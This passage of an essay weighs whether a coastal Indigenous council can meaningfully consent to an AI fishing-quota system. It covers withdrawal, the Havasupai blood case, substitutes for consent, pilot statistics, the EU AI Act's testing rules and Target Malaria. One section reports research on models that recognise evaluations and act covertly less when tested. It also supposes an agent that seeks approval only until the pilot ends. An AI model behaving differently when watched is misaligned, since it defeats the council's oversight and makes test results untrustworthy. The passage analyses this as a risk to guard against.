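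Stopping the system also takes planning, because boats will still need quotas afterward. An abrupt shutdown in mid-season could start a race for the remaining fish, so the last column of the table matters as much as the third. The council should choose the fallback before it signs, when nobody is under pressure, and should be able to order the switch without the company's agreement.

With quarterly updates over a ten-year contract, the council would face 40 votes, not counting any that follow incidents. The Expert Mechanism reports that Indigenous peoples complain of "consultation fatigue" and of "manufactured" consent. The first can lead to the second, because a company that keeps asking may eventually get approval from the people who still have the energy to attend.

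The simplest remedy is to update less often, which would leave ten votes if the company issued one version a year. Alternatively, the company could make small updates with notice, and the council would vote only on larger ones. The contract might define a small update as one that changes no boat's quota by more than 2 per cent when the adviser runs it on the same past records. She should measure the change from the version the council last voted on, because small cuts compound. A rule against resubmitting a rejected version within a year would also help. The 2005 workshop also said that all sides need equal access to money, people and materials, so the company should pay for the people's meetings and advisers on terms that leave the people in charge of both.

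### What a people can take back

The council can withdraw permission for future acts, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done. The Prindle Institute's *When You Withdraw Permission From an AI Agent, Who Has to Listen?* describes a hypothetical AI assistant that arranges a repair visit for an elderly neighbour. She changes her mind and the screen shows the task as stopped, but the work order has already reached the contractor, and a reminder still goes out the next morning. If the company's AI agent closed a fishing ground and the council reversed the decision an hour later, buyers might already have ordered fish elsewhere. The agent would have to keep a list of everyone it had told so that it could correct each message, and someone would have to compensate the boats that had turned back.

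Data are also hard to take back once a model has learned from them, but withdrawal is much easier if the company trains a separate model on the coastal people's records, which it can delete when they leave. If it puts their records into one model that serves a dozen ports, it would have to retrain that model for everybody, and it would probably resist. Asking people again when a system gains new abilities, as Pistilli and Trevelin suggest, helps little if the company cannot remove anyone's data from the system. The council should therefore settle how the company will store and use the records before handing them over.

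Lost skills are worse, because the company cannot restore them. Suppose 30 people on the coast know how to set quotas by judgement and argument, a tenth of those remaining stop each year, and nobody replaces them. After ten years about 10 would be left. The people on the coast would still have the same contractual right to withdraw, but they would be much less able to use it.

To return to the earlier practice, the people would need several things that cost money while the system is working well:

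- **Records.** Their own complete copy of the catch data, in a form that they can read without the company's software.
- **Practice.** The skippers could keep setting quotas for one of the four species each year, in rotation, with younger fishers taking part.
- **Authority.** The committee that used to settle quotas should go on meeting and keep its legal power to set them.
- **Money.** A deposit from the company, held by a third party, could pay for the first seasons after withdrawal.

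Keeping one species out of the system gives up some of the benefit the people hoped for, and an argument about one species isn't quite the same as an argument about all four. None of these measures would bring back an overfished stock either. The right to withdraw therefore deals well with uncertainty about slow effects that people can notice early, but poorly with sudden or irreversible harm.

### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

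Institutions have betrayed Indigenous peoples, which gives them a further reason to doubt the institutional approach. The Havasupai, who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, agreed to give blood to researchers at Arizona State University. The research had most of the safeguards that defenders of the approach would look for.

The Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) gives a full account of what followed, taken mostly from an investigator's report. Because of the stage the case had reached, the court stated the facts in the light most favourable to the Havasupai.

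John Martin, an anthropologist at the university, had worked with the Havasupai since 1963. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked him to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. Martin approached the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably would not be interested in that, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately, she applied for a grant to study schizophrenia among them, and she received it.

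The tribal council authorised research on a genetic link to diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*. By the court's account, researchers took blood from more than 200 people between 1990 and 1992. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that about 400 people gave blood over a period ending in 1994, and that all of them signed a form allowing research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* disputes that the researchers obtained written informed consent and says they mentioned only diabetes. In return for people's participation, the university let 15 members attend some summer courses for free.

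The diabetes research soon failed. In November 1991 Markow reported too little genetic variation among the Havasupai to explain the disease. Nobody told the Havasupai that this work had ended. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the blood for at least four doctoral dissertations and for papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon.

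The people found out more than eleven years after that paper, partly by luck. Martin, who thought the project had ended long before, learned of the other research in 2002 and complained to the university the following year. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the people, attended a student's defence of a dissertation based on the samples. She asked how the researchers had obtained permission and got an equivocal answer. Days later Martin told the tribal council that the university might have mishandled the blood.

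On 9 May the council banished the university and its employees from the reservation. When the council announced a press conference three days later, the university asked it to hold off and offered an outside investigation. The investigator's report ran to 152 pages, with 319 exhibits.

The Havasupai Tribe and 52 of its members sued in 2004. In its first claim letter, the tribe had explained that it could not name a sum because the university had not disclosed what had happened to the blood. The tribe later asked for $50 million, and a trial court ruled against it because its letters did not contain facts supporting the amount. The Court of Appeals reversed that decision in 2008 based on the rules about claim letters, without deciding whether anyone's consent had been valid.

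The parties settled in April 2010. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of blood samples, compensation for 41 plaintiffs, scholarships and a joint search for money to build a clinic and a high school. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, give the compensation as $700,000, or about $17,000 per plaintiff.

Markow maintained that she had obtained permission for wider genetic research (Turtle Talk, *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement*, 2010). The form's wording gives her some support for studying schizophrenia, which is a behavioural or medical disorder, but much less for studying ancient migration, which is not. Under the 2005 workshop's rule, consent covers only what participants reasonably understood they were agreeing to, which by most accounts was diabetes research.

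A defender of the institutional approach might answer that this was a case of withheld information rather than radical ignorance, because Markow had planned the schizophrenia research from the start, and that the institution failed to do its job. That is fair for the schizophrenia research, though perhaps not for every later dissertation. But the approach asks people to rely on institutions where they lack information, and they can judge whether to do so only by how institutions have behaved.

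The university's ethics review board did not protect the Havasupai from the disputed research. According to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, the board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia. So it knew of a purpose that the Havasupai say nobody made clear to them. A right to withdraw would not have helped from 1991 to 2003 either, because donors who thought the research was over had no reason to withdraw.

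Research rules can also miss the harm the people complained of. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that American research regulations exempt samples that nobody can link to a named person, although research on those samples can still stigmatise the group they came from. If the fishery company removed every skipper's name from the catch records, an insurer could still use them to raise premiums for the whole coast.

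The settlement changed less than its terms suggest. Biomedical Odyssey's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) points out that it set no legal precedent. Nanibaa' Garrison interviewed people about the case's effect on genetic research. Her interviewees had become more aware of Indigenous concerns, but they either saw no direct effect on their own work or felt a need to protect themselves by using broad consent forms or avoiding Indigenous communities. A broader form would have weakened the Havasupai's legal position without giving them any more information.

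Distrust harms the peoples themselves. In one claim letter, lawyers for the Havasupai plaintiffs wrote that many now feared going to the health clinic or giving blood for a diagnosis. The Navajo Nation separately passed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002, which was still in force in July 2024. Its members have avoided what happened to the Havasupai, but they may miss treatments that depend on such research.

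The safeguard that worked was the Havasupai council's own power to exclude the university. An investigation was offered within days of the council using it. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* reports 42 interviews with tribal leaders, researchers, members of tribal review boards and others about giving tribal institutions a regular role in research through their own approvals and binding agreements. Participants still saw gaps, and a small people may struggle to find enough reviewers. For the fishery, this favours an adviser the company cannot dismiss and a shutdown the council can carry out itself. The council also needs regular access to the company's records, so that it doesn't depend on one of its members attending the right meeting.

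## The view that consent is the wrong test for uncertain technologies

The three views so far disagree about whether the council can give informed consent, but they all assume that its consent would entitle the company to go ahead. Some philosophers and lawyers reject that assumption. They think that when nobody can foresee a technology's effects, its use needs another justification, such as a public vote or a fair division of the risks. A milder doubt exists even in medicine, where writers have often treated informed consent as what makes an action acceptable. *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill, 2001) argues that informed consent "provides only limited justification", and perhaps even less as computers store more personal data.

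### A rule made for individual patients

A patient who refuses an operation stops only her own operation. If the same rule governed technology, anyone put at risk by a technology could stop its use for everybody. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) calls the result "a society of stalemates", in which you could forbid other people to drive in your town because they might run you over, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal.

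The problem gets worse as the group gets larger. Suppose 2,000 adults live on the coast and each is 99.9 per cent likely to accept the quota system. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is 0.999^2,000, or about 14 per cent.

Hansson later argued that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees, but not its dealings with groups. Nobody can say precisely who belongs to an affected group, and giving each member a veto is unrealistic. His main objection was that seeking consent means asking people to accept a finished proposal, when they ought to take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

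The worries about membership and vetoes are much weaker objections to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). The coastal people knows who its members are, and its council votes once for all of them, so no single skipper can block the system. Stalemate is still possible when several groups must agree. If ten ports fish the same stock, each has a veto and each is independently 90 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all ten agree is about 35 per cent. Some defenders of collective consent would therefore weight each party's say by what it has at stake. A port that lives off the stock would have more say than a restaurant that might pay slightly more for its fish.

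Hansson's complaint about finished proposals applies to the company's first offer, because the company had built the software before it spoke to anyone. But this is a reason to ask for consent earlier rather than to stop asking for it. James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, made a similar point in an IPS News interview, *The State Does Not Lose Sovereignty If It Respects Indigenous Rights*. He asked for open processes in which Indigenous peoples can influence decisions, and rejected the belief that consent is "about saying yes or no, about who wins".

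Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, considers differences between medicine and technology other than scale. Most people agree that health is worth pursuing, so a doctor rarely has to defend the purpose of a treatment, but people often dispute the purpose of a technology. Opponents of 3G mobile phone masts, for example, dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". A patient has also accepted the basic premises of medicine by the time she sees a doctor, whereas people on the coast did not seek out a quota system.

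The remaining difference she sees between medicine and engineering is how easily experts can separate estimating a risk from judging whether it is worth taking. In medicine this is fairly easy, because researchers test a drug under controlled conditions for a narrow use. Experts can estimate the risk and leave the judgement to the patient. Engineers have to assume how people will use a device, in what surroundings, and what might make it fail. Their assumptions differ and are partly moral or social, so their estimates already contain some of the judgement.

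Asveld concludes that technology needs a wider debate than medicine does, one that includes aims, but that an individual layperson's view should carry less decisive authority. Her premises support the wider debate better than they support the reduced authority. An engineer's estimate of wrong quotas might assume, for example, that skippers will report their catch honestly, which the skippers know more about than the engineer does. And if the estimates contain moral assumptions, experts with the final say would be deciding moral questions as well as technical ones. Her conclusion is also about individuals, so it leaves room for a council with a binding vote.

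### Four ways to respond when consent is weak

*Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes a similar problem in American law. The law has come to rely more on consent over the past half-century, while unequal power, poor information and political polarisation have made people doubt the value of consent. Levinson and Pozen sort the possible responses into four strategies. The table compares one of their examples with how the same strategy might look on the coast.

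| Strategy | Example from Levinson and Pozen | In the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the standard | A click on a box makes a binding contract that the customer has not read | The company treats attendance at two briefings as agreement |
| Abandon consent | The law could forbid some uses of personal data, whatever customers agree to | The state licenses quota systems and does not ask the council |
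| Strengthen the rules that protect consent | European data protection law requires consent to be specific, informed and open to withdrawal | The company must complete the model disclosure and wait for a recorded vote |
| Repair the conditions behind consent | Labour unions reduce the employer's advantage in bargaining | The people has its own statisticians, rival bids and enough money to say no |

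Lowering the standard is the most common response. Levinson and Pozen give two reasons why it persists: even poor consent gives some evidence of what people want, and better consent can be too expensive. A company selling an unpredictable system has another reason to favor a lower standard, because it can claim that no demanding one could ever be met. For the coastal people, this may be worse than openly abandoning consent, because a company that would otherwise have to find another justification can claim that a worthless signature is enough.

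Levinson and Pozen think the case for a legal system to keep relying on consent is weakest where people value consent mainly as a means to something else and it persistently fails to deliver that thing. They put data privacy in this group. Contract and sexual intimacy are different because consent is part of what makes them worth having.

By this test, the coastal people could treat parts of the same deal differently. A law that stopped the company from selling catch records to insurers would protect the skippers without taking away much of their self-government, but a law that let a ministry choose who may fish would take away a lot of it.

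Stronger rules suit a council that wants to keep the power to decide, but Levinson and Pozen doubt that such rules achieve much by themselves. Compulsory disclosure often gives people too much information, too little, or the wrong kind, and it does not change the imbalance of power. If the fishery would go bankrupt without the company's money, a better table of unknowns will not make the council much freer to refuse.

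Levinson and Pozen therefore prefer to repair the underlying conditions, though they admit that this involves a "consent–consent tradeoff". People who bargain together gain power over the other side but lose some control over their own terms. In *Janus* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that public-sector unions could no longer take fees from employees who had not agreed to pay. The ruling protected those employees' individual consent but reduced what the workforce could win collectively.

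A dozen ports that negotiated with the company as a bloc could afford their own testing laboratory and might insist on one update a year. A port that wanted something different would have to accept the common contract. FPIC already involves this trade within a single people, since the skippers give up individual vetoes in return for a council that the company can't divide.

More bargaining power would help the council obtain withheld information and force the company to study effects that nobody has investigated, but it would not help with effects that cannot be predicted.

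### What the substitutes would secure

A state that abandoned consent would need another test of which risks are acceptable. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists nine principles from the literature, one of which is consent. Four kinds of substitute matter most for the fishery.

Hansson's own proposal is that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right gives way only if the risk to a person is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them gain from being allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect. People who live beside a factory may never buy its product, but may use products made in factories near other people.

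Hansson contrasts this with ordinary risk analysis, which only compares total benefits with total risks. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical plant. A repairman could fix it at a 90 per cent risk of dying, or the plant could release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in a thousand risk of dying. Sending the repairman in would cause 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would cause 10, so by that standard the plant should send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

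The fishery could have a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose the extra $300,000 a year is the net result of 40 larger boats each gaining $9,500 and 20 small ones each losing $4,000. A majority of owners might vote for the system, but Hansson's rule would not allow it until the small boats' owners got a fair share. If fairness meant equal gains of $5,000, the larger boats' owners would have to hand over a total of $180,000 a year. A majority vote does not guarantee any such payment.

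**Democratic authorisation.** A public vote doesn't need unanimity and can include people whom the council does not represent, such as those in the neighbouring port. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) presents a formal model in which society first decides which options are acceptable and later chooses among them. An option fails if only a few voters consent to it. This could work well for software with many possible outputs, because voters could exclude a kind of quota rule without foreseeing every quota.

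*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic AI requires a way for the public to raise problems collectively once a system is running, as well as an early vote. But a small people can easily be outvoted in a democracy. In a national electorate of five million, 2,000 coastal adults would have 0.04 per cent of the votes.

Unlike consent, a liability rule that makes the company pay for harm covers losses that nobody predicted and gives the company a reason to look for them beforehand. But the people harmed usually have to prove what caused their loss, which can be hard. In another of Hansson's examples, a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About 15 of them fall ill instead of 10, and nobody can tell which five the chemical affected.

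Likewise, if ten boat owners usually go out of business in a decade and fifteen do under the quota system, none of the fifteen can show that he was one of the extra five. The contract could make the company pay each of them a third of his losses, but with so few boats, the company could still argue that the increase was due to chance.

Safety rules protect people who never had a real choice, such as crew members who depend on whatever the boat owners and the council accept. An inspector may be able to demand files that the company would not show a customer. The rules still apply when the council is tired, divided or outmatched in negotiation.

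These are real advantages, but the substitutes for consent face the same uncertainty that was supposed to make consent the wrong test. Voters know no more than the council about the system's effects on families. A regulator can't set a limit on a harm it hasn't thought of. Nobody can say that a system will work to each person's advantage without knowing what it will do. Arrangements that respond to events work better. For example, the company can promise to pay for whatever damage occurs, and the boat owners can agree now on how to divide whatever they gain.

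Officials may also be unsure which test is right. One popular method is to score each option under several moral theories and weight the scores by the decision-maker's confidence in each theory. Van de Poel rejects this method, partly because a public body that imposes a risk should be able to give moral reasons for it, and having the highest score is a weak reason. He favours deliberation that tries to fit the various considerations together, but the tests of acceptable risk do not specify who should deliberate.

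### The reply that the decision belongs to the people

Defenders of FPIC answer that the decision belongs to the people whose fishery it is. They see FPIC as an expression of self-determination, so the council's power to decide does not depend on whether it can forecast the results. Governments make decisions about war, currency and immigration under deep uncertainty, and nobody concludes that a better-informed country should make those decisions for them. A lack of information makes a decision harder, but it does not give someone else the right to make it.

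Even in medicine, the right to decide does not rest entirely on expertise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that informed consent lets one non-expert overrule many expert physicians on some interventions. The state's claim to decide about the fishery is weaker than the physicians' claim, because the state is no better informed than the council when effects are truly unpredictable.

A state might reply that it is only doing what the people would have chosen with full information. The philosopher Arnon Keren criticises a general form of this idea in the work of Philip Kitcher and James Fishkin, who suggest that policy on some scientific questions should follow the decision an informed public would make, not the public's actual vote. Keren argues that this imagined decision may be evidence about which policy is wise, but has no authority and does not make any policy legitimate.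 In the fishery case, it is also unclear what a fully informed council would know if the facts do not yet exist.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to require consent. *From Informed Consent to No Consent?* (2015) quotes the philosopher Tuija Takala, who saw little reason to relax the rules of consent in genetics when the promised benefits were so uncertain. The same objection applies to the company, which can hardly claim both that the system's effects are too unpredictable for the council to judge and that its benefits are large enough to excuse going ahead without the council.

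Some UN language suggests that consent is a protection rather than a form of authority. The United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples* describes standards of consultation and consent as "best conceptualized as safeguards", which might imply that a better safeguard could replace them. But a later United Nations report treats resource extraction by Indigenous peoples themselves as an exercise of self-determination, and has a section on their right to oppose extraction by others. If consent safeguards the power to decide, among other things, then replacing it with an outside regulator would remove part of what consent protects.

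### Where protection and authority come apart

Suppose a national board of biologists would set 150 seriously wrong quotas a year and the council's own committee would set 300. If consent exists only to protect people from harm, the committee's 150 extra errors are a strong argument for letting the board decide. If consent expresses the people's authority, they are a strong argument for the council to hire biologists. The council could also follow its own procedures perfectly and still approve a system that ruins the crews, in which case it would have exercised its authority without protecting them.

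The two purposes also explain differently why consent should be informed. If consent is meant to protect people, ignorance defeats it whatever the cause, because people cannot screen out harms they don't know about. If consent is an exercise of authority, the cause of the ignorance matters. A company that hides the results from another port is steering the council's decision, so the vote is no longer fully the council's own. An effect that nobody could have predicted gives the company no such control, and the council can still decide for itself. Effects that the company never studied are harder to classify, because the company has not lied about them, but its choice of what to study has limited what the council can know.

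Defenders of authority have to say how far it extends, because the council has no authority over the neighbouring port, which fishes the same stock. If the neighbours are another Indigenous people with an equal claim, neither council can settle the matter alone, and they may need a joint body with rules that both accept.

People are also likely to disagree about cases where a council harms its own members. One arrangement would require both the council's agreement and compliance with minimum safety rules, so that a regulator could block a system but never impose one. People on both sides could accept this for most deployments, since it keeps the council's veto and gives the crews some protection. They would still disagree about a people whose fishery is failing and who want to try a system the regulator considers too dangerous. Those who value consent as protection can support the ban, while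 those who value it as authority will ask what gives the regulator the right to decide how much the people may risk to save their own fishery.

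## Whether a pilot can supply the missing information

A council deciding how much to risk will usually want to learn more first, and the obvious way is to run a pilot, a limited deployment meant to produce information before deciding on full deployment. The company could let its system set quotas for ten of the coast's 60 boats for six weeks, and the council could then vote after seeing some results.

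### The case for starting small

In 1980, David Collingridge described the problem that pilots are supposed to solve, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in TU Delft's *Managing Uncertainty and Ignorance*). In the fishery, the council could rewrite the quota rules this winter with a single vote. In ten years it would know what the rules had done to the crews, but few people would remember how to set quotas without the software.

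Better forecasts would help with the early part of the problem, but van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, thinks they usually leave some effects unknown. They can also draw attention to dramatic but very unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all matter on the planet, which diverts attention from more important questions about nanotechnology. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what it does, and change it before people depend on it.

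Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it. Launching such a technology is a social experiment, even if nobody calls it that, and a pilot only makes the experiment deliberate. This is a good argument for a pilot to a ministry that would otherwise launch the full system at once, but it is less persuasive to the coastal people, who can also decline any experiment.

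Van de Poel drew up 16 conditions for judging when such experiments are acceptable. He took requirements from three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule), grouped them under four principles of medical ethics and adapted them to technology.

| Principle | Conditions | In a fishery pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility without lock-in; no damage to resilience | Try the system on old catch records first, start with ten boats, and keep the people's own quota committee at work |
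| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefits; a clear division of responsibilities | Some evidence that quotas could improve, and a named person who must act when something goes wrong |
| Respect for autonomy | Subjects are informed; democratically legitimised bodies approve; subjects can influence the experiment; subjects can withdraw | A council vote, a say for the ten crews in what the pilot measures, and a way out for each boat |
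| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or gain particular benefits; hazards and benefits are fairly divided; harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated | Large boats take part as well as small ones, and a fund covers losses |

These are duties that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and van de Poel does not want anyone to use them as a checklist.

Van de Poel left individual informed consent out of the conditions because of the problems with membership and vetoes that Hansson also raised, and because the information a rational person would need sometimes does not exist. An engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger had suggested that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel doubted that a majority decision by such a group would still count as informed consent.

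His doubt is weaker for free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which a people holds collectively. But his replacement is approval by "democratically legitimized bodies", and a national parliament in which the coastal people has almost no votes could qualify. For Indigenous peoples, the approval has to come from their own institutions.

### A pilot also needs consent

In the pilot, ten crews would fish under quotas set by the system, so the company needs the people's consent before the pilot begins. The consent has to be informed, but the pilot is supposed to produce the information that consent requires. If the council knows too little to approve the system, it seems to know too little to approve the pilot, and a preliminary pilot would have the same problem.

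The usual answer, that a smaller act needs less information, is mostly right, because what people have to understand depends on what they are authorising. To approve the system for ten years, the council needs some idea of what it will do to the fishery over that time, but to approve six weeks for ten boats, it needs to know the worst that those six weeks could do, which a contract can limit. If each boat normally earns $3,000 a week and the company guarantees that income, the company will pay at most 10 × 6 × $3,000, or $180,000, and a bad quota won't reduce the crews' income. If the people's own biologists also set the total catch, the stock is protected too. The council can then accept the pilot without knowing how often the system makes mistakes.

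The company can also reduce the need for a live pilot. After testing the system on old catch records, it could do a shadow run, in which the system calculates this season's quotas while the skippers go on setting the real ones. The council can compare the two sets of quotas every week. Nobody's catch changes, although the company still receives the data. A live pilot is then justified only to answer questions the shadow run leaves open, such as how skippers behave when they have to follow the system's quotas.

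Some pilots can still have larger effects than their size suggests. A loss that is negligible across the fleet may put one boat out of business. The company can cancel a quota in a minute, but a skipper who missed the best fortnight of the season cannot go back and fish it. The pilot also affects crews outside it, because the boats divide a shared total, so permission from ten willing skippers would not be enough. The council should exclude decisions that are dangerous even once, such as opening a spawning ground.

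The protections that make a pilot acceptable also make it less informative. If the system may not open spawning grounds during the pilot, the council learns nothing about how it would handle them. A skipper with a guaranteed income has little reason to contest a bad quota or hide part of his catch, so the council would learn little about either. The argument from smallness therefore resolves the circularity only for effects that a safe pilot can produce.

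### What 300 clean decisions would show

Suppose the pilot covers 300 quota decisions and none causes serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p* per decision, the chance of seeing no serious harm in the pilot is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. The council can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent, in the sense that a higher rate would produce a pilot without serious harm less than one time in twenty. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without harm. Here that is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

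At 20,000 decisions a year, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 200 serious harms a year. The true number could be zero, but the council cannot yet rule out 200. The pilot covers only 300 decisions, which the full system would make in five or six days.

To lower the bound to ten harms a year, or 0.05 per cent, the council would need 6,000 decisions without a serious harm. That is nearly four months of full operation, which hardly counts as a pilot. A single harm among the 300 decisions would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, or a little over 300 harms a year.

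A clean result can also come from luck. The company's most optimistic forecast was 100 seriously wrong quotas a year, a rate of 0.5 per cent. A system with that rate would get through 300 decisions without a seriously wrong quota about 22 per cent of the time. If the company ran the same pilot in five ports, it would have about a 72 per cent chance of at least one clean result to show the council, so the council should ask to see the results from all five.

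The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **The cases are independent.** Suppose the 300 decisions are 30 for each of ten boats, and the system either treats a boat well throughout or badly throughout. The pilot has then tested ten cases, not 300, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent of boats.
- **Someone would notice a harm.** If the pilot detects only half of the serious harms, a clean result leaves room for about 400 a year instead of 200.
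- **The system stays the same.** The bound applies to the version in the pilot, which the company plans to replace within three months.
- **The setting stays the same.** A pilot in calm weather with ten experienced volunteers says little about the whole fleet after a bad winter.

### Effects that a small pilot misses

Some effects appear only at full scale. If the system sends ten boats to a new ground, they will probably find room there, but 60 boats may not. Ten crews with larger catches will not change the price of fish at the harbour, and the neighbouring port will not change its own rules because of a six-week trial. A pilot could even show a gain when full adoption would cause a loss. The ten boats might do well because the other 50 are still fishing in the old places, and extending the system to everyone would then remove the advantage.

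Detecting slow effects requires a longer trial, not just more participants. Van de Poel points out that people have operated nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, so in some respects the technology is no longer experimental. But they have hardly any experience of storing nuclear waste, which has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, the quota software might be well tested for dividing a catch, while its effects on children who grow up with it remain almost untested. A six-week pilot could not show whether young people will learn to argue about quotas when they no longer have to.

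Disasters are often too rare to show up in a pilot. An error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions has only a 0.3 per cent chance of happening in the pilot, compared with about 18 per cent in a full year. The council would learn more about such errors by having its adviser try to cause one in a simulation.

For AI, later updates are the hardest gap for a pilot to fill. The company would issue 40 versions over ten years. Testing each version on 300 decisions would take 12,000 decisions in total, and a clean result would still leave the bound for that version at 1 per cent. If the council renews its consent after each deployment, it will be deciding again with little new evidence.

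### Models that recognise a test

Everyone is likely to behave unusually well during a pilot. The company will send its best engineers and answer complaints within the hour. Skippers who know that the trial ends in six weeks will tolerate things they would otherwise fight, and none will sell a boat because of the trial.

Some AI models also behave differently in tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while people scored 0.92. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested. The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones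 are unlikely to be worse at spotting a test.

This matters little for a narrow program that turns catch records into quotas, since it probably has no concept of a test. It matters much more for an AI agent that runs the company's side of the fishery. The agent might ask the council before closing a fishing ground throughout the pilot, and stop asking once it sees signs that the pilot is over. Adding more trial decisions to the 300 would not reveal this, because the agent would behave differently after the pilot. Only the people have to know that a pilot is taking place, so the company could remove clues such as a project name or an end date from what the agent sees. The council's adviser could also compare the agent's conduct before and after launch.

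### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already has rules for pilots of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, on which it places stricter duties. Article 60 lets developers test these systems in real conditions before selling them, and Article 61 requires subjects to consent freely before they take part. *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, where the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the legal text, says subjects must first be told the nature and objectives of the test, its "possible inconvenience", how long it will last, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. According to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61*, they may refuse or withdraw at any time without giving reasons or being disadvantaged.

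A developer knows all of this before the test starts. The Act therefore avoids the circularity by having people consent to a described test and not to its effects. That is sensible for a short test with reversible results. But a bad quota could do more harm to a family than the word "inconvenience" suggests. The developer also has to explain what it hopes to find out, but it cannot tell people what the results will be.

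A test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. The national authority must approve the developer's plan, which sets out the test's aims, methods, place, population and monitoring. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law requires an explicit decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* describes an exception to the consent rule for police systems where asking people for consent would prevent the test.

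The law would fit the coastal people badly, even if it treated fishing quotas as high-risk, which is doubtful. Recital 141 of the Act, which explains the purpose of the rules, refers to the consent of "natural persons", meaning individuals. Individual consent works for a program that marks exams, because a teacher can mark the papers of students who refuse. But a skipper who refuses a quota test still shares the fish with those who accepted it, and the Act gives his people no collective vote.

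The council would also struggle to learn from tests elsewhere. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers must register their tests, but only the authorities can see the entries unless the developer agrees to publish them. The council might have no way to find out that a test had taken place in another port, let alone that it had gone badly.

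In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, but it did not postpone Articles 60 and 61. It also extended Article 60 to AI in more kinds of regulated product, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the extended rules apply. The result is slightly odd because the postponed provisions include those that classify systems as high-risk.

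A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of another group of products, including vehicles and machinery. The states must keep the consent requirement, but the article omits Article 60's condition that a system's decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded, presumably because nobody can reverse a collision. If a test's effects can't be reversed, its small size is a much weaker reason for letting people agree to it with little information.

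### Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research project that has worked in Burkina Faso since 2012, ordered its experiments by how far their effects could spread. It eventually aims to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, rather than the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population by itself.

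The project began with a much more limited step, releasing sterile males near the village of Bana after the national authorities and the community had agreed. According to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, the team wanted to estimate how many males survived each day, whether they joined mating swarms, how far they flew and how many wild mosquitoes there were. A small release is enough to estimate all of these, and sterile males leave no descendants.

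For the next stage, the project used fertile male mosquitoes that mostly father sons. They carried no gene drive, so the genetic change should die out over some generations. The biosafety and environmental agencies approved the release in July 2025. An ethics committee also approved it, and Target Malaria says the communities at the field sites agreed. On 11 August the team released 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025).

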